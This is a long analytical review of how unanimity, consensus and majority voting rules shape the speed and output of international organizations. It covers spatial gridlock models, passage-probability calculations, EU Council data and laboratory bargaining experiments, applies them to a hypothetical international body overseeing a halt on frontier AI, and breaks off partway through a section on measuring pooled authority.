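# How Voting Rules Affect the Speed and Output of International Organizations

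## Voting rules in international organizations and how decisiveness is measured

International organizations are bodies that states create, usually by treaty, to make decisions together. In some, any member can block a proposal, while in others a majority can pass it over the objections of the rest. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied these voting rules for decades, mostly in trade, security and European lawmaking. Among other things, they have examined whether organizations that allow majority votes make more decisions, or make them sooner, than those in which every member holds a veto.

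States that agreed to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) would face the same issue. After signing, they would have to decide whether to keep, change or lift the halt, and the voting rule would affect how soon they decided and whether they decided at all. No international body has that power today, so evidence about how an "AI halt body" would behave has to come from organizations that do other work.

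### The rules

Under unanimity, a single vote against a proposal defeats it. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, uses this rule for matters such as foreign policy, the admission of new members and the harmonization of indirect taxes, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*. An abstention does not block the decision, so a government can let a measure pass without endorsing it.

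Consensus means adoption without a vote when no member formally objects. The best-known case is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose founding agreement counts only objections from members present at the meeting, as quoted in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025). In effect, each of the 166 members has a veto. In 2024, for example, 126 members asked the WTO to incorporate an investment agreement that would have bound only themselves, and India refused to join the consensus. Unanimity differs from consensus in requiring members to vote in favor, but the two rules work almost the same way for a state determined to block a decision.

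A simple majority is more than half of the votes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that handles safety at sea and marine pollution, uses this rule to decide on regulations, conventions and its budget, with one equal vote per state (Hooghe and Marks, 2014, *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*).

Qualified majority voting (QMV) requires more support than a simple majority. In the EU Council, a proposal needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must also contain at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law by themselves. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) includes this condition in its model. The Council uses QMV for about 80% of its legislative work.

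Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes. In the International Monetary Fund, a state's votes depend mainly on its quota, which is roughly its financial stake. An organization can combine weighted voting with almost any threshold for passing a proposal. If the threshold is high enough, a single member with a large share of the votes can block a proposal.

Petróczy and Csató measure how permissive a voting rule is by calculating the share of all possible combinations of states voting yes that would pass a proposal. They call this share the "decisiveness index". It is 13.2% for qualified majority voting (QMV) in the EU Council, exactly half for a simple majority of 27 equal votes, and one in about 134 million if all 27 must vote yes. The index depends only on the voting rule and treats every combination as equally likely, although real governments' alliances and habits make some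 combinations more likely than others. The studies that matter most for an AI halt body look at what organizations actually did.

### Written rules and actual practice

An organization's practice can differ greatly from what its treaty allows. The South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that WTO members may vote when consensus fails, and that a three-fourths majority may adopt binding interpretations of the agreements. But Van den Bossche finds only a few votes in thirty years, including one on the admission of Ecuador in the 1990s, and attributes their rarity to how highly members value consensus.

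NATO's 1949 treaty, with limited exceptions, does not specify how the allies should make decisions, according to a 2024 memo by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). But NATO holds no votes and says it has made all its decisions by consensus since 1949, at every level down to the subordinate committees.

Organizations are hard to compare when their formal voting rules differ from their practice. *Voting rules in international organizations*, a post by the legal scholar Eric Posner introducing a paper of the same name, lists the WTO among bodies with supermajority rules. The treaty supports that classification, but in practice the WTO decides by consensus, as NATO does. Most large datasets record the formal rule, because treaties are available and informal practices are hard to code. An unused right to vote may still affect bargaining, since a government that expects to lose a vote has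 less reason to hold out.

### Pooling and delegation

Voting rules are part of a larger choice about how much authority states give up. Political scientists divide that choice into pooling and delegation.

Pooling means that member states give up their individual vetoes and make joint decisions under majority rules, so any one of them can be outvoted. Hooghe and Marks also consider whether decisions bind the members and whether each state must ratify them first. The scores that later researchers use build on these elements.

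Delegation means that members hand powers to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. The risk for a state here is instead that the body may pursue its own aims.

Pooling and delegation need not go together. The IMO pools a great deal of authority, but its staff of about 300 mainly provides secretarial support to committees of governments. In the Andean Community, a regional bloc in South America, the secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take member states to court, while the governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both. Hooghe and Marks found almost no correlation (0.02) between pooling and delegation across 72 organizations in 2010.

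The distinction matters for an AI halt body, because its members could keep all their vetoes and still let a technical secretariat suspend a training run on its own authority. A study of voting rules alone would miss this way of reaching a quick decision.

### Three ways to measure decisiveness

Decisiveness is how readily an organization reaches decisions. The simplest measure is the number of decisions it makes per year. *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023) covers 36,987 policy acts that the main decision-making bodies of 13 organizations adopted between 1980 and 2015.

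Counting decisions requires judgement. The UN Security Council issues separate resolutions, but ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations publish a communiqué summarizing their meeting, so the team split such summaries into individual acts. A simple count also gives equal weight to acts of very different importance, such as a climate agreement and a rule on an organization's own staff pensions. An organization with a narrow mandate will look slow beside the EU even if it runs smoothly. An AI halt body might have one momentous decision to take in a year, and a count would be a very poor measure of its ability to take it.

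Other researchers time each proposal from its introduction to its adoption. That requires dated records, which the European Commission kept in a database called PreLex. Häge (2011), in *The European Union Policy-Making Dataset*, turned these records into event histories of more than 29,000 EU decision-making processes between 1975 and 2009. Proposals still undecided when the data end are called censored observations, because only their minimum duration is known. Dropping them would make a slow organization look faster than it is.

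The other difficulty is deciding when a negotiation starts. Measuring from the formal proposal leaves out any earlier consultation. NATO may well be right that its negotiations are generally rapid because the allies consult regularly and often know each other's positions in advance, but that consultation takes time too.

The remaining measure is recorded blocking, the number of times a member or a minority stops a proposal that others support. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed that the organization start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. The United States did not support the proposal, and it failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Van den Bossche reports that the count was 86 in April 2025. The same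 disagreement therefore added 16 failures in 19 months, although no one's position changed much. A researcher could count the 102 failures as separate blocked decisions or as a single one.

Blocked proposals can also be missing from voting records. In the EU Council, member states' ambassadors may indicate beforehand how their ministers will vote, which helps the presidency judge whether a text is ready. The Council automatically publishes the votes when it adopts a law, but a text without enough support to pass may never come to a vote, so no defeat is recorded.

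Different measures of decisiveness can give very different results. Suppose twenty states run a fisheries council by unanimity. The chair consults every government privately and puts forward only proposals that all of them will accept. The members then switch to a two-thirds majority, under which seven states together can still block a proposal, and they start raising their real disputes in meetings.

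| In a typical year | Under unanimity | Under a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals put forward | 6 | 30 |
| Decisions adopted | 6 | 20 |
| Average time from proposal to adoption | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| Proposals blocked | 0 | 10 |

Before the reform, the council takes few decisions, but it takes them quickly and no proposal is ever blocked. Afterwards it adopts more than three times as many decisions, yet it looks slower and more obstructed. Counting decisions would suggest that the reform succeeded, while timing proposals or counting vetoes would wrongly suggest that it failed, because the private soundings that used to eliminate contested ideas were never recorded. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach opposite results even if neither contains an error.

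### Why a decisive body may still be a bad one

None of these measures captures the quality of the decisions. Petróczy and Csató explicitly do not claim that a higher index is better, since decisions may be less stable when states can form winning coalitions in more ways. For example, if one majority lifted a halt in March and another restored it in June, the halt would be close to useless even though it would score well on output.

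Deciding quickly can also be harmful. A body overseeing an AI halt might lift it within a week because of a safety test that had missed something, and a veto would then have been useful. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members fail to decide. A veto protects the halt if the halt stays in force until members vote to lift it, but can end the halt if it lapses unless they renew it.

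Members also fail to carry out some of the decisions they adopt. The IMO's conventions bind only after enough states have ratified them, and as membership grew, the two-thirds requirement became increasingly hard to meet. A count of adopted conventions would not have shown this problem. Since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed that a state has ratified unless it objects within a set period. Van den Bossche argues more generally that a minority is unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against its vital interests. He offers this as a judgement and does not test it, but it is hard to dismiss for an AI halt, because a vote would achieve little if the state that refused to comply was one of the few with the chips and data centres to train frontier systems.

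In *Voting rules in international organizations*, Posner and Sykes argue that the central difficulty is less great-power politics than designing a voting system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on issues they care about at a steeply rising price, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt yet.

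### States choose their own rules

The main weakness of the evidence is that states choose their voting rules, so the rules are not randomly assigned. States often grant majority votes where they already agree and keep the veto where they expect to fight. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists the matters that require unanimity as those that member states consider sensitive, among them the EU's long-term budget, family law and social security. If a researcher finds that the Council passes laws faster under QMV than under unanimity, the rule may be the cause, but it may also be that governments would find product standards easier to settle than taxes under any rule.

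This selection problem makes majority voting look more effective than it is, but the bias can also run the other way. Hooghe and Marks argue that the incentive to give up the veto is strongest in organizations with very many members, where the number of possible vetoes makes agreement hard. If states turn to majority voting because they struggle to agree, the organizations that use it will include some where agreement is hardest, and a simple comparison will understate what the rule achieves. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) uses data on 266 organizations to study why states choose particular voting rules, and finds patterns linking the rule to the setting in which states choose it.

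Researchers can partly correct for this selection problem. They can follow one organization before and after it changes its rule, which holds the membership and subject matter roughly constant, although governments may agree to the change just when their views have converged. They can also compare proposals on similar subjects. In a laboratory they can assign the rule themselves, which removes the selection problem entirely, but the participants are volunteers rather than governments. States would very probably consider an AI halt a sensitive matter, because it affects both national security and economic power. The most plentiful evidence, which comes from majority votes on subjects where governments had little to fear from losing, is therefore the least useful for studying a halt.

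## What voting theory predicts about blocking and delay

Theorists avoid the selection problem by assuming what each government wants. They hold those preferences fixed, change only the voting rule, and work out which decisions can still pass. The results are exact for the imagined council, but whether they apply to a real one depends mainly on how governments tend to vote and whether decisions that are hard to pass are also slow.

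### Seven members on a line

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, represent a single policy question, such as how strict a pollution limit should be, as a line. Each council member has a favorite policy on the line and always prefers policies closer to it. The status quo, the policy already in force, is also a point on the line, and it remains in force unless enough members prefer something else.

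Suppose seven members each prefer a different limit, from 1 (the laxest) to 7 (the strictest), and the present limit is 2. Members 3 to 7 want a stricter limit, but under unanimity they fail because it would leave members 1 and 2 worse off. No limit from 1 to 7 can be changed under this rule, since member 1 loses from any tightening and member 7 loses from any loosening.

If five votes suffice, members 3 to 7 can tighten a limit set at 2 without the others. They need member 3's vote, and member 3 has no reason to tighten a limit that is already at 3 or above. Similarly, members 1 to 5 can loosen any limit above 5, and member 5 has the decisive vote. A limit between 3 and 5 cannot change. At 3.5, for instance, four members want a stricter limit and three want a laxer one, so neither side has five votes.

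Under a simple majority those four members win. Both sides now need member 4, who sits in the middle, so the only limit safe from change is one at exactly 4. Schulz and König use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that no sufficiently large coalition will change.

| Votes needed, of seven | Gridlock interval | Width | Combinations of votes that pass, of 128 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
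| 7 (unanimity) | 1 to 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 8 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 29 | 22.7% |
| 4 (simple majority) | 4 only | 0 | 64 | 50% |

The width also depends on how far apart the members are. If all the distances between them grow by half, the interval under five of seven widens from 2 units to 3. But Schulz and König point out that disagreement widens the interval only if it pushes the decisive members apart. If member 7 moves to 20 and the others stay where they are, the interval under unanimity runs from 1 to 20. Under five of seven it still runs from 3 to 5, because five members can outvote the other two, however extreme those two become.

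Giving a second body a veto can undo much of the benefit of dropping unanimity. The European Parliament gained a veto over some EU laws in 1993. If its middle member sat at 8 on this line, the interval under the five-of-seven rule would run from 3 to 8, almost as wide as under unanimity among the governments alone.

### Counting combinations of votes

The last two columns of the table use the method behind Petróczy and Csató's decisiveness index, which other researchers call the passage probability. The method ignores what members want and assumes that each of the seven votes yes or no by coin toss, which gives 2^7 = 128 equally likely combinations. Only one has all seven votes in favour. If five votes are enough, 29 combinations pass, of which 21 have exactly five votes in favour, seven have six and one has seven. Lowering the threshold to four adds another 35.

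If every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, each new member halves the chance that a proposal passes under unanimity. König and Bräuninger, in *From an ever-growing towards an ever-slower Union?*, count the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, as one more actor that has to agree. One combination in 128 passed with the six founding states, and about one in 8,000 with twelve. They see this decline as the reason the twelve turned to qualified majority voting in 1986 to complete the single market.

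Qualified majorities also become rarer as a council grows, even if the required share of votes stays the same. If each vote is treated as a coin toss, a larger council tends to split closer to evenly. The chance of at least five yes votes from seven members is 22.7%, but the chance of at least ten from fourteen is 9.0%, and of at least twenty from twenty-eight only 1.8%. The EU followed this pattern as it grew. Baldwin and Widgrén (2004), in *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty*, put the passage probability for qualified majority voting at 21.9% with six members, 9.8% with twelve and 7.8% with fifteen.

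### The EU's Nice and Lisbon rules

This method became prominent when the EU was preparing to admit a dozen new members. The Treaty of Nice set the voting rules that the Council used from 2004 to 2014. With 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of 345 weighted votes (about 74%), cast by at least 14 states with at least 62% of the population. The Treaty of Lisbon abolished the weighted votes and introduced today's thresholds of 55% of states and 65% of the population.

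Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, calculated a passage probability of 2.03% under Nice and 12.83% under Lisbon. Under Nice, the weighted-vote threshold was the main obstacle, since coalitions that met it nearly always met the other two conditions. Baldwin and Widgrén had already obtained 2.1% for Nice and 12.9% for a draft constitution with the same thresholds as Lisbon. For 28 members, Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, checked all 268,435,456 possible coalitions by computer and found that 1.9% passed under Nice and 13.9% under Lisbon. The small differences between studies come from the membership and population data, not the arithmetic.

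The method is good for catching mistakes about what a rule does. In 2023 a Franco-German working group suggested thresholds of 60% of states and 60% of the population. This seemingly mild change would raise the number of states required from 15 to 17, and Petróczy and Csató calculate that it would cut the share of passing combinations from 13.2% to 8.4%, an effect the working group had not examined.

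The method was much less reliable as a forecast of what the Council would do. Baldwin and Widgrén warned in 2004 that tough decisions would be "extremely difficult" under the Nice rules. Real Instituto Elcano's *Is the double majority really double?* called such criticism largely exaggerated. Hosli and colleagues cite studies that found no significant fall in the general pace of decisions after the 2004 enlargement.

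Their own explanation is that governments are not equally likely to vote yes or no. They recalculated the probability of passage for 28 states, giving each a better than even chance of voting yes. The last column below adds the probability under unanimity, which is a single state's chance of voting yes raised to the 28th power.

| Chance that each state votes yes | Nice rules | Lisbon rules | Unanimity |
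|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% | below 0.1% |
| 60% | 11% | 37% | below 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 65% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 76% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% | 5% |

If each state has a 50% chance of voting yes, the Lisbon rules look seven times as permissive as the Nice rules. At 90%, the two sets of rules are almost equally permissive. Before 2004, governments supported almost 98% of the proposals that came to a formal vote. Unanimity is still much more restrictive at that level of support, since only 57% of proposals would pass if all 28 states voted yes 98% of the time, independently of one another.

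Governments' votes are not independent either. Hosli and colleagues sorted the member states into five blocs by their prime ministers' political family, and assumed that blocs with similar left–right positions tend to vote alike. This raised the probability of passage under the Nice rules by 14 percentage points, even with each bloc as likely to vote no as yes. When votes are correlated, lopsided results are more common, so proposals reach a high threshold more often.

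Governments vote on a text after negotiating it, often for a long time, so the 98% rate of yes votes is partly a product of the bargaining that the voting rule is supposed to influence. It does not show that governments agreed from the start. Hosli and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out the length and intensity of the negotiations.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

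Unanimity does badly on both methods, yet states keep choosing it for the matters they care about most. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) offer a reason in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule before knowing which questions will come up, and they divide the costs of any rule into two parts.

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's interests. Suppose any resident of a town could order road repairs at the expense of all taxpayers. Residents would each order repairs to their own street, and everyone would pay for far too many repairs. Requiring more people to agree reduces these costs, and under unanimity they fall to zero, because anyone can block a decision that would harm them.

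Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. If that number is *n*, the best rule minimizes *C(n) + D(n)*, the sum of external costs and decision costs. The required number should rise until requiring one more vote would increase decision costs by as much as the added protection reduces external costs.

Buchanan and Tullock expect decision costs to rise steeply as a voting rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs five votes out of seven and one supporter demands too much in return, the other four can seek the vote of one of the two remaining members instead. Under unanimity they cannot replace anyone, so each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the agreement. Their definition of decision costs includes the value of agreements that never happen, so the theory measures delay and outright failure on the same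 scale.

This reasoning does not favour a simple majority, because the total cost could be lowest when the required share of votes is 40%, 60% or 90%. The best rule will also differ between subjects. People will accept long negotiations in return for something close to a veto when a decision could take away valuable rights. They will settle for less protection on routine matters, or when a decision has to treat everyone alike. The EU's practice of keeping unanimity for taxes and other sensitive subjects fits this pattern.

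Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a rule cannot predict whether they will usually win or lose under it, but states often can. They concede that their analysis has little relevance where one lasting coalition starts with a clear advantage. Governments negotiating an AI halt would know whether they had frontier developers on their territory. The theory can explain why governments with these developers would want a veto and others would not, but it does not identify a rule that both groups would accept.

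In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock add that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. Their case for any easier rule therefore rests on these decision costs, so it matters whether rules that make blocking easier actually slow decisions.

### From blocking to delay

The seven-member model does not include time. Its members know one another's preferences and vote once, and policy either changes immediately or stays as it is. A wider gridlock interval means that more policies cannot change, but the interval's width alone does not predict how long the remaining decisions take.

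Schulz and König bridge this gap by assuming that wider intervals mean slower decisions. Suppose the limit stands just above 3 and a change needs five votes. The model predicts deadlock, but in practice the members who want a stricter limit have reason to win over member 3. They can offer money, give way on another question or promise support later. Such deals take time to arrange, and members need more of them when the interval is wide. Schulz and König call the assumption a conjecture from a static model and leave a theory of duration to future research. Their study of EU laws found longer delays under unanimity, as the assumption predicts, but the finding does not show whether side deals caused them.

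In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge accepts the empirical findings but rejects the theory behind them. If side deals regularly overcome deadlock, the model should include them. It is also unclear why side deals should be slow. Governments that know exactly what the others want could agree on a package at once, while even a single simple question could take months if they don't know. Häge likewise objects that coalition counts measure the proportion of combinations that pass, not how long a decision takes.

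His alternative is a computer simulation of negotiations held in rounds. In the version with 27 negotiators, 20 must agree, so 8 can block. Negotiators start at their preferred positions and may join the nearest group that is at least as large as their own. They are more likely to move if they are impatient and the group is close, or if the others are about to outvote them. In these simulations, larger councils took longer and impatient negotiators finished sooner. Wider disagreement added only a little time, and a split into two opposing camps added none.

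That last result is hard to believe. It follows from Häge's assumption that once enough negotiators belong to groups that can block, the groups compromise immediately, however far apart they are, and the negotiations end. In a real dispute, reaching that compromise might be the slowest stage. The simulation also does not compare voting rules, because the threshold is 72% in every run. Under unanimity, each negotiator could block alone from the beginning, so the model would implausibly have them all agree immediately.

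Two features of the spatial model could explain speed. One is the gridlock interval, also called the core, and the other is the winset, the set of alternatives that enough members would support over the present policy. Under five of seven, limits at 1 and at 2.9 both lie outside the gridlock interval, so the council can change either. From 1, five members will support any new limit up to 5. From 2.9, they will support only a limit between 2.9 and 3.1, because member 3 rejects anything further away. *The core or the winset?* (Drüner, Klüver and colleagues, 2018) compared the two features as explanations for how long EU decisions take. Of the two, the winset had the strong and systematic effect, with smaller winsets going together with longer negotiations. A voting rule may therefore influence speed mostly through the size of the winset, which depends on where the present policy lies.

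Unanimity is probably usually slower, since side deals and holding out are both plausible causes of delay. However, these explanations don't provide an estimate of the delay in days or months.

### Protection for any status quo

Neither the spatial model nor the coalition count measures whether the current policy is good. Under unanimity, one member of seven can preserve a pollution limit at 7 that the other six want to loosen, or a limit at 1 that the other six want to tighten. Kirsch and Langner want a council's passage probability to be high enough for it to act, but low enough that a small majority cannot dominate a large minority. The right balance depends on whether wrongly changing a policy would do more damage than wrongly keeping it, which cannot be determined by mathematics.

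A veto that protected an AI halt would therefore make it just as hard to tighten one that proved too weak. The spatial model also assumes that the status quo does not change while members argue. But a halt defined by the computing power used in training would become laxer in effect each year without any vote, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. A single member content with that change could block the others from correcting it.

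## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority rule

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which groups need a majority and which need unanimity. The participants are usually students, but they bargain over real money, so they lose money if they agree late.

### The bargaining game

Most of these experiments use a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A group divides a sum of money. A computer picks one member at random to propose a share for everyone, and the whole group votes. If enough members accept, everyone gets the proposed share and the game ends. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks, the computer picks a proposer again, and the group votes on a new division.

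In the standard theoretical solution, the first proposal passes under either rule, and the rule affects only how the money is divided. Suppose three people are dividing £20 that shrinks by 10% after each failed vote. Someone who votes no can expect, on average, a third of the remaining £18, so an offer of £6 is just worth accepting. Under majority rule the proposer needs only one other vote, so they offer £6 to one person and nothing to the other, and keep £14. Under unanimity they offer £6 to both and keep £8.

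In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) used 48 students at Oxford to test Buchanan and Tullock's argument that unanimity encourages holding out. Each student played the £20 game 15 times in groups of three, randomly regrouped each time. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each member wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then drew one proposal to count. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70% under unanimity.

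Part of that gap arises because three yes votes are harder to collect than two, but the students also voted differently under the two rules. Under both rules, they accepted about 90% of offers above 31% of the money. When the offer was at the level where a person should in theory be indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, they rejected 64% under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a student who votes no under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity the next proposer still needs that student's vote.

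Participants who rejected an offer gained very little by holding out. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow, they turned down an average of 28% of the £20 and were then offered an average of 32% of the remaining £18, about 16 pence more. The groups also lost little from delay. If the first-round failure rates held in every round, a group would lose an average of about 30 pence of its £20 under majority rule and 80 pence under unanimity.

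In return, unanimity protected all members. Almost all proposers under unanimity asked for between 31% and 40% for themselves, while under majority rule, 78% of proposals in the last ten games left one member with nothing.

### Whether larger groups pay more for unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimous agreement to take more time and effort in larger groups. Miller and Vanberg (2014) tested this in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* with 101 Oxford students. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50. This time the money halved after each failed vote.

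| First-round proposals that passed | Majority | Unanimity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, money shrinks by 10% | 87% | 70% | 17 points |
| Three members, money halves | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Seven members, money halves | 75% | 67% | 8 points |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. The gap between the rules was narrower in larger groups, although that could be chance. There were only eight sessions, and when Miller and Vanberg account for students in the same session influencing one another, even the effect of unanimity in small groups is significant only at the 10% level.

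The larger groups coped with unanimity because their members were more accommodating. Under unanimity, members of three-person groups accepted 84% of others' proposals. If members of seven-person groups had accepted proposals at that rate, independently of one another, only 35% of proposals would have won all six of the other votes. They actually accepted 91%, and 67% of proposals passed. They also accepted 75% of offers that gave them less than an equal share, compared with 57% in groups of three. Holding out therefore seems a weaker explanation than it did in the first experiment. In this experiment, Miller and Vanberg found tougher voting under unanimity only for low offers in groups of three.

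Even a seven-person group is much smaller than the EU Council, which has 27 member states. If 26 partners each independently accepted 91% of proposals, only 9% of proposals would pass. To reach unanimity, a body of that size needs members who are much readier to accept proposals than the students were, or a chair who finds out what members will accept before they vote.

### A single member with a veto

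In some organizations only certain members can block a decision. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied this arrangement in groups of three where one member could veto anything the majority passed. After a failed proposal, the money available to the group shrank by 50% in the committees that Sung's *Dissertation abstract* calls "urgent" and by 5% in the "non-urgent" ones.

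*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that committees with a veto player took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little. Most of the extra delay occurred when a member without the veto proposed a division and could not get it passed immediately. Veto players also earned more money, and the veto was worth more than the right to propose.

The evidence is mixed on whether people reject proposals more often when they lose little by doing so. Miller and Vanberg's groups of three passed nearly the same share of proposals whether a failed vote cost them a tenth of the money or half of it. The effect is still plausible, and governments may well behave the same way.

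### Whether talking removes the delay

Miller and Vanberg's students did not talk to each other, although diplomats spend much of their time talking. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) had 155 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divide 250 tokens in groups of five, always by unanimity. The sum shrank by 20% after each failed vote. In three of the six sessions, members could send public or private messages before the proposer submitted a division.

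In the last five of the 15 games, 44% of first proposals failed in the silent groups, compared with 7% in the groups that could talk. The silent groups lost about 15% of the money to delay, and the others lost 1%.

In the first game, only 6% of the silent groups' proposals failed, and 44% were exact equal splits. In the last five games, only 7.5% were equal splits, because proposers had learned to ask for more, and the others often refused. Early agreement in an organization may therefore be a poor guide to how easily its members will agree later.

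When members could send messages, 88% of proposals in the last five games gave everyone exactly 50 tokens. Most messages were public, and 80% of the conversations about the game contained appeals to fairness such as "Let's just do 50 each." Agranov and Tergiman had earlier run the same experiment under majority rule, where members mostly wrote privately to the proposer and competed for a place in the winning coalition by offering to accept less. Delay almost disappeared there too, but the proposer got much more of the money.

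Free conversation removed nearly all the delay, but these groups had an unusually easy problem. Five people with equal claims were dividing tokens that split evenly into 50 each, and everyone knew all the facts. Governments negotiating over fish quotas or missile inspections seldom have such an obvious way to divide things equally.

In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), each second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, leaving each player with a fixed fallback payment. Groups under unanimity talked for longer than those under majority rule, and their talks broke down more often, especially when the fallback payments were unequal. The delay occurred in the conversation before the vote, so a study that timed only formal proposals would miss it.

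Tremewan and Vanberg relaxed the rules on who makes an offer and when. They still found more delay under unanimity, so the effect does not depend on the Baron–Ferejohn game's rigid turns.

### When waiting is worthwhile

In all these games, an early agreement is better for the group than a late one. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) tested a game in which waiting could be better. Groups of three began with a budget of $24 and could talk freely. If they did not agree, there was a 20% chance that the game would end and everyone would get nothing. Otherwise they played another round, in which the budget was equally likely to be $24 or a larger sum ($48 in some sessions and $96 in others).

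When the larger sum is $48, a group that waits for it can expect $32 on average, so it should turn down the $24. Majority rule gives the proposer a reason to settle anyway. If the group would accept any budget in the next round, it could expect $28.80 from waiting, or $9.60 per member. The proposer can buy one vote for $9.60 now and keep $14.40, leaving the third member with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay both other members $9.60 and keep only $4.80, so the proposer also does better by waiting. An early draft of *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* calls settling too soon "unjustified agreement" and waiting with nothing to gain "unjustified delay."

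The students behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. When $48 was possible, groups put off the first $24 in 83% of games under unanimity and 52% under majority rule, and earnings were almost the same under both rules. When $96 was possible, the figures were 96% and 76%, and groups earned more under unanimity, averaging $56.25 compared with $47.13 under majority rule.

Some groups never had a chance to earn more than $24. They earned $22.75 under unanimity and $23.63 under majority rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This fits Agranov and Tergiman's finding that unanimity does little harm when people can talk and the problem is simple.

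In the 2024 experiment, groups that delayed more did at least as well when waiting could bring a larger budget, so the number of delays alone is hard to interpret. However, the students knew the exact odds of getting the larger budget, whereas a government asked to wait for better evidence must guess whether it will arrive.

### From students to governments

Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that their participants could bargain hard only by rejecting proposals. A more serious limitation is that nobody in the basic game prefers the status quo. Everyone has nothing until the group agrees, so no agreement can leave anyone worse off. In the pollution example, by contrast, the member who wanted the laxest limit had every reason to block any tightening forever. The experiments cover bargaining over a shared gain but leave out governments that prefer no decision, so they probably understate how often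 unanimity ends in deadlock.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues that comes closer to regulation. Groups of three had to choose a policy, and each member preferred a different one. First proposals passed much more often when the group also had money to share out. Schulz and König had assumed that side deals slow a council down, but here they sped up agreement. However, the groups already had the money available, whereas ministers have to find it.

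Almost all the groups also consisted of strangers who would not bargain again as a fixed group. Governments meet for decades and can return a favor or punish a refusal. The survey warns against simply extending results from single decisions to standing committees, where the evidence is newer and sparser. In one set of repeated experiments, groups that needed more votes were again slower to agree, but they also borrowed less to pay for private benefits. In another, each decision became the status quo for the next round, and a veto player's share gradually rose.

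In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. This design is more realistic, but it brings back the selection problem.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to governments, because it appears in groups of different sizes and with different costs of delay. The size of the effect does not carry over, because a gap of 17 percentage points among students dividing £20 cannot be converted into months of negotiation between states. Unlike a student who turns down £6, a minister answers to others, and may become more popular at home by refusing a deal that would benefit the country. Security is also harder to divide than money. A government that believes an agreement would leave it exposed to a rival may refuse any payment offered in return, and under unanimity one such government can block the agreement.

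## How the pooling of authority is measured and which organizations adopt it

States choose the voting rules of international organizations themselves, whereas researchers assign the rules in laboratory experiments. One organization often has several rules. It might admit new members by unanimity, pass its budget by a two-thirds majority and set technical standards by a simple majority. To compare organizations, researchers have to reduce these rules to a score, and then ask why some organizations score higher than others.

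The most detailed attempt to measure pooling is the Measure of International Authority (MIA). *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) publishes the current release, which has yearly scores for pooling and delegation in 76 organizations from 1950, or from the organization's founding if that was later, to 2019.

### From treaty to score

*How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) explains that coders score each organization from its written rules. They work through 34 items, using treaties, protocols and rules of procedure, and count a reform from the year it takes effect. The paper also lists four kinds of doubt that coders flag, such as thin information or disagreement among themselves. Coders include only bodies with a formal role in decisions. In the EU, they code the Council of ministers but not the committee of ambassadors that prepares its meetings, so bargaining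 among the ambassadors does not affect the score.

The items cover six decision areas: admitting members, suspending them, changing the organization's constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy. Coders can divide policy making into as many as five streams, such as binding conventions and voluntary programs. In each area, they assess agenda setting (who can make a proposal and how) separately from the final decision.

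Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, set out the arithmetic. Each voting rule has a value:

| Who decides | Value |
|---|---|
| Each state for itself | 0 |
| States together, by unanimity or consensus | 0.33 |
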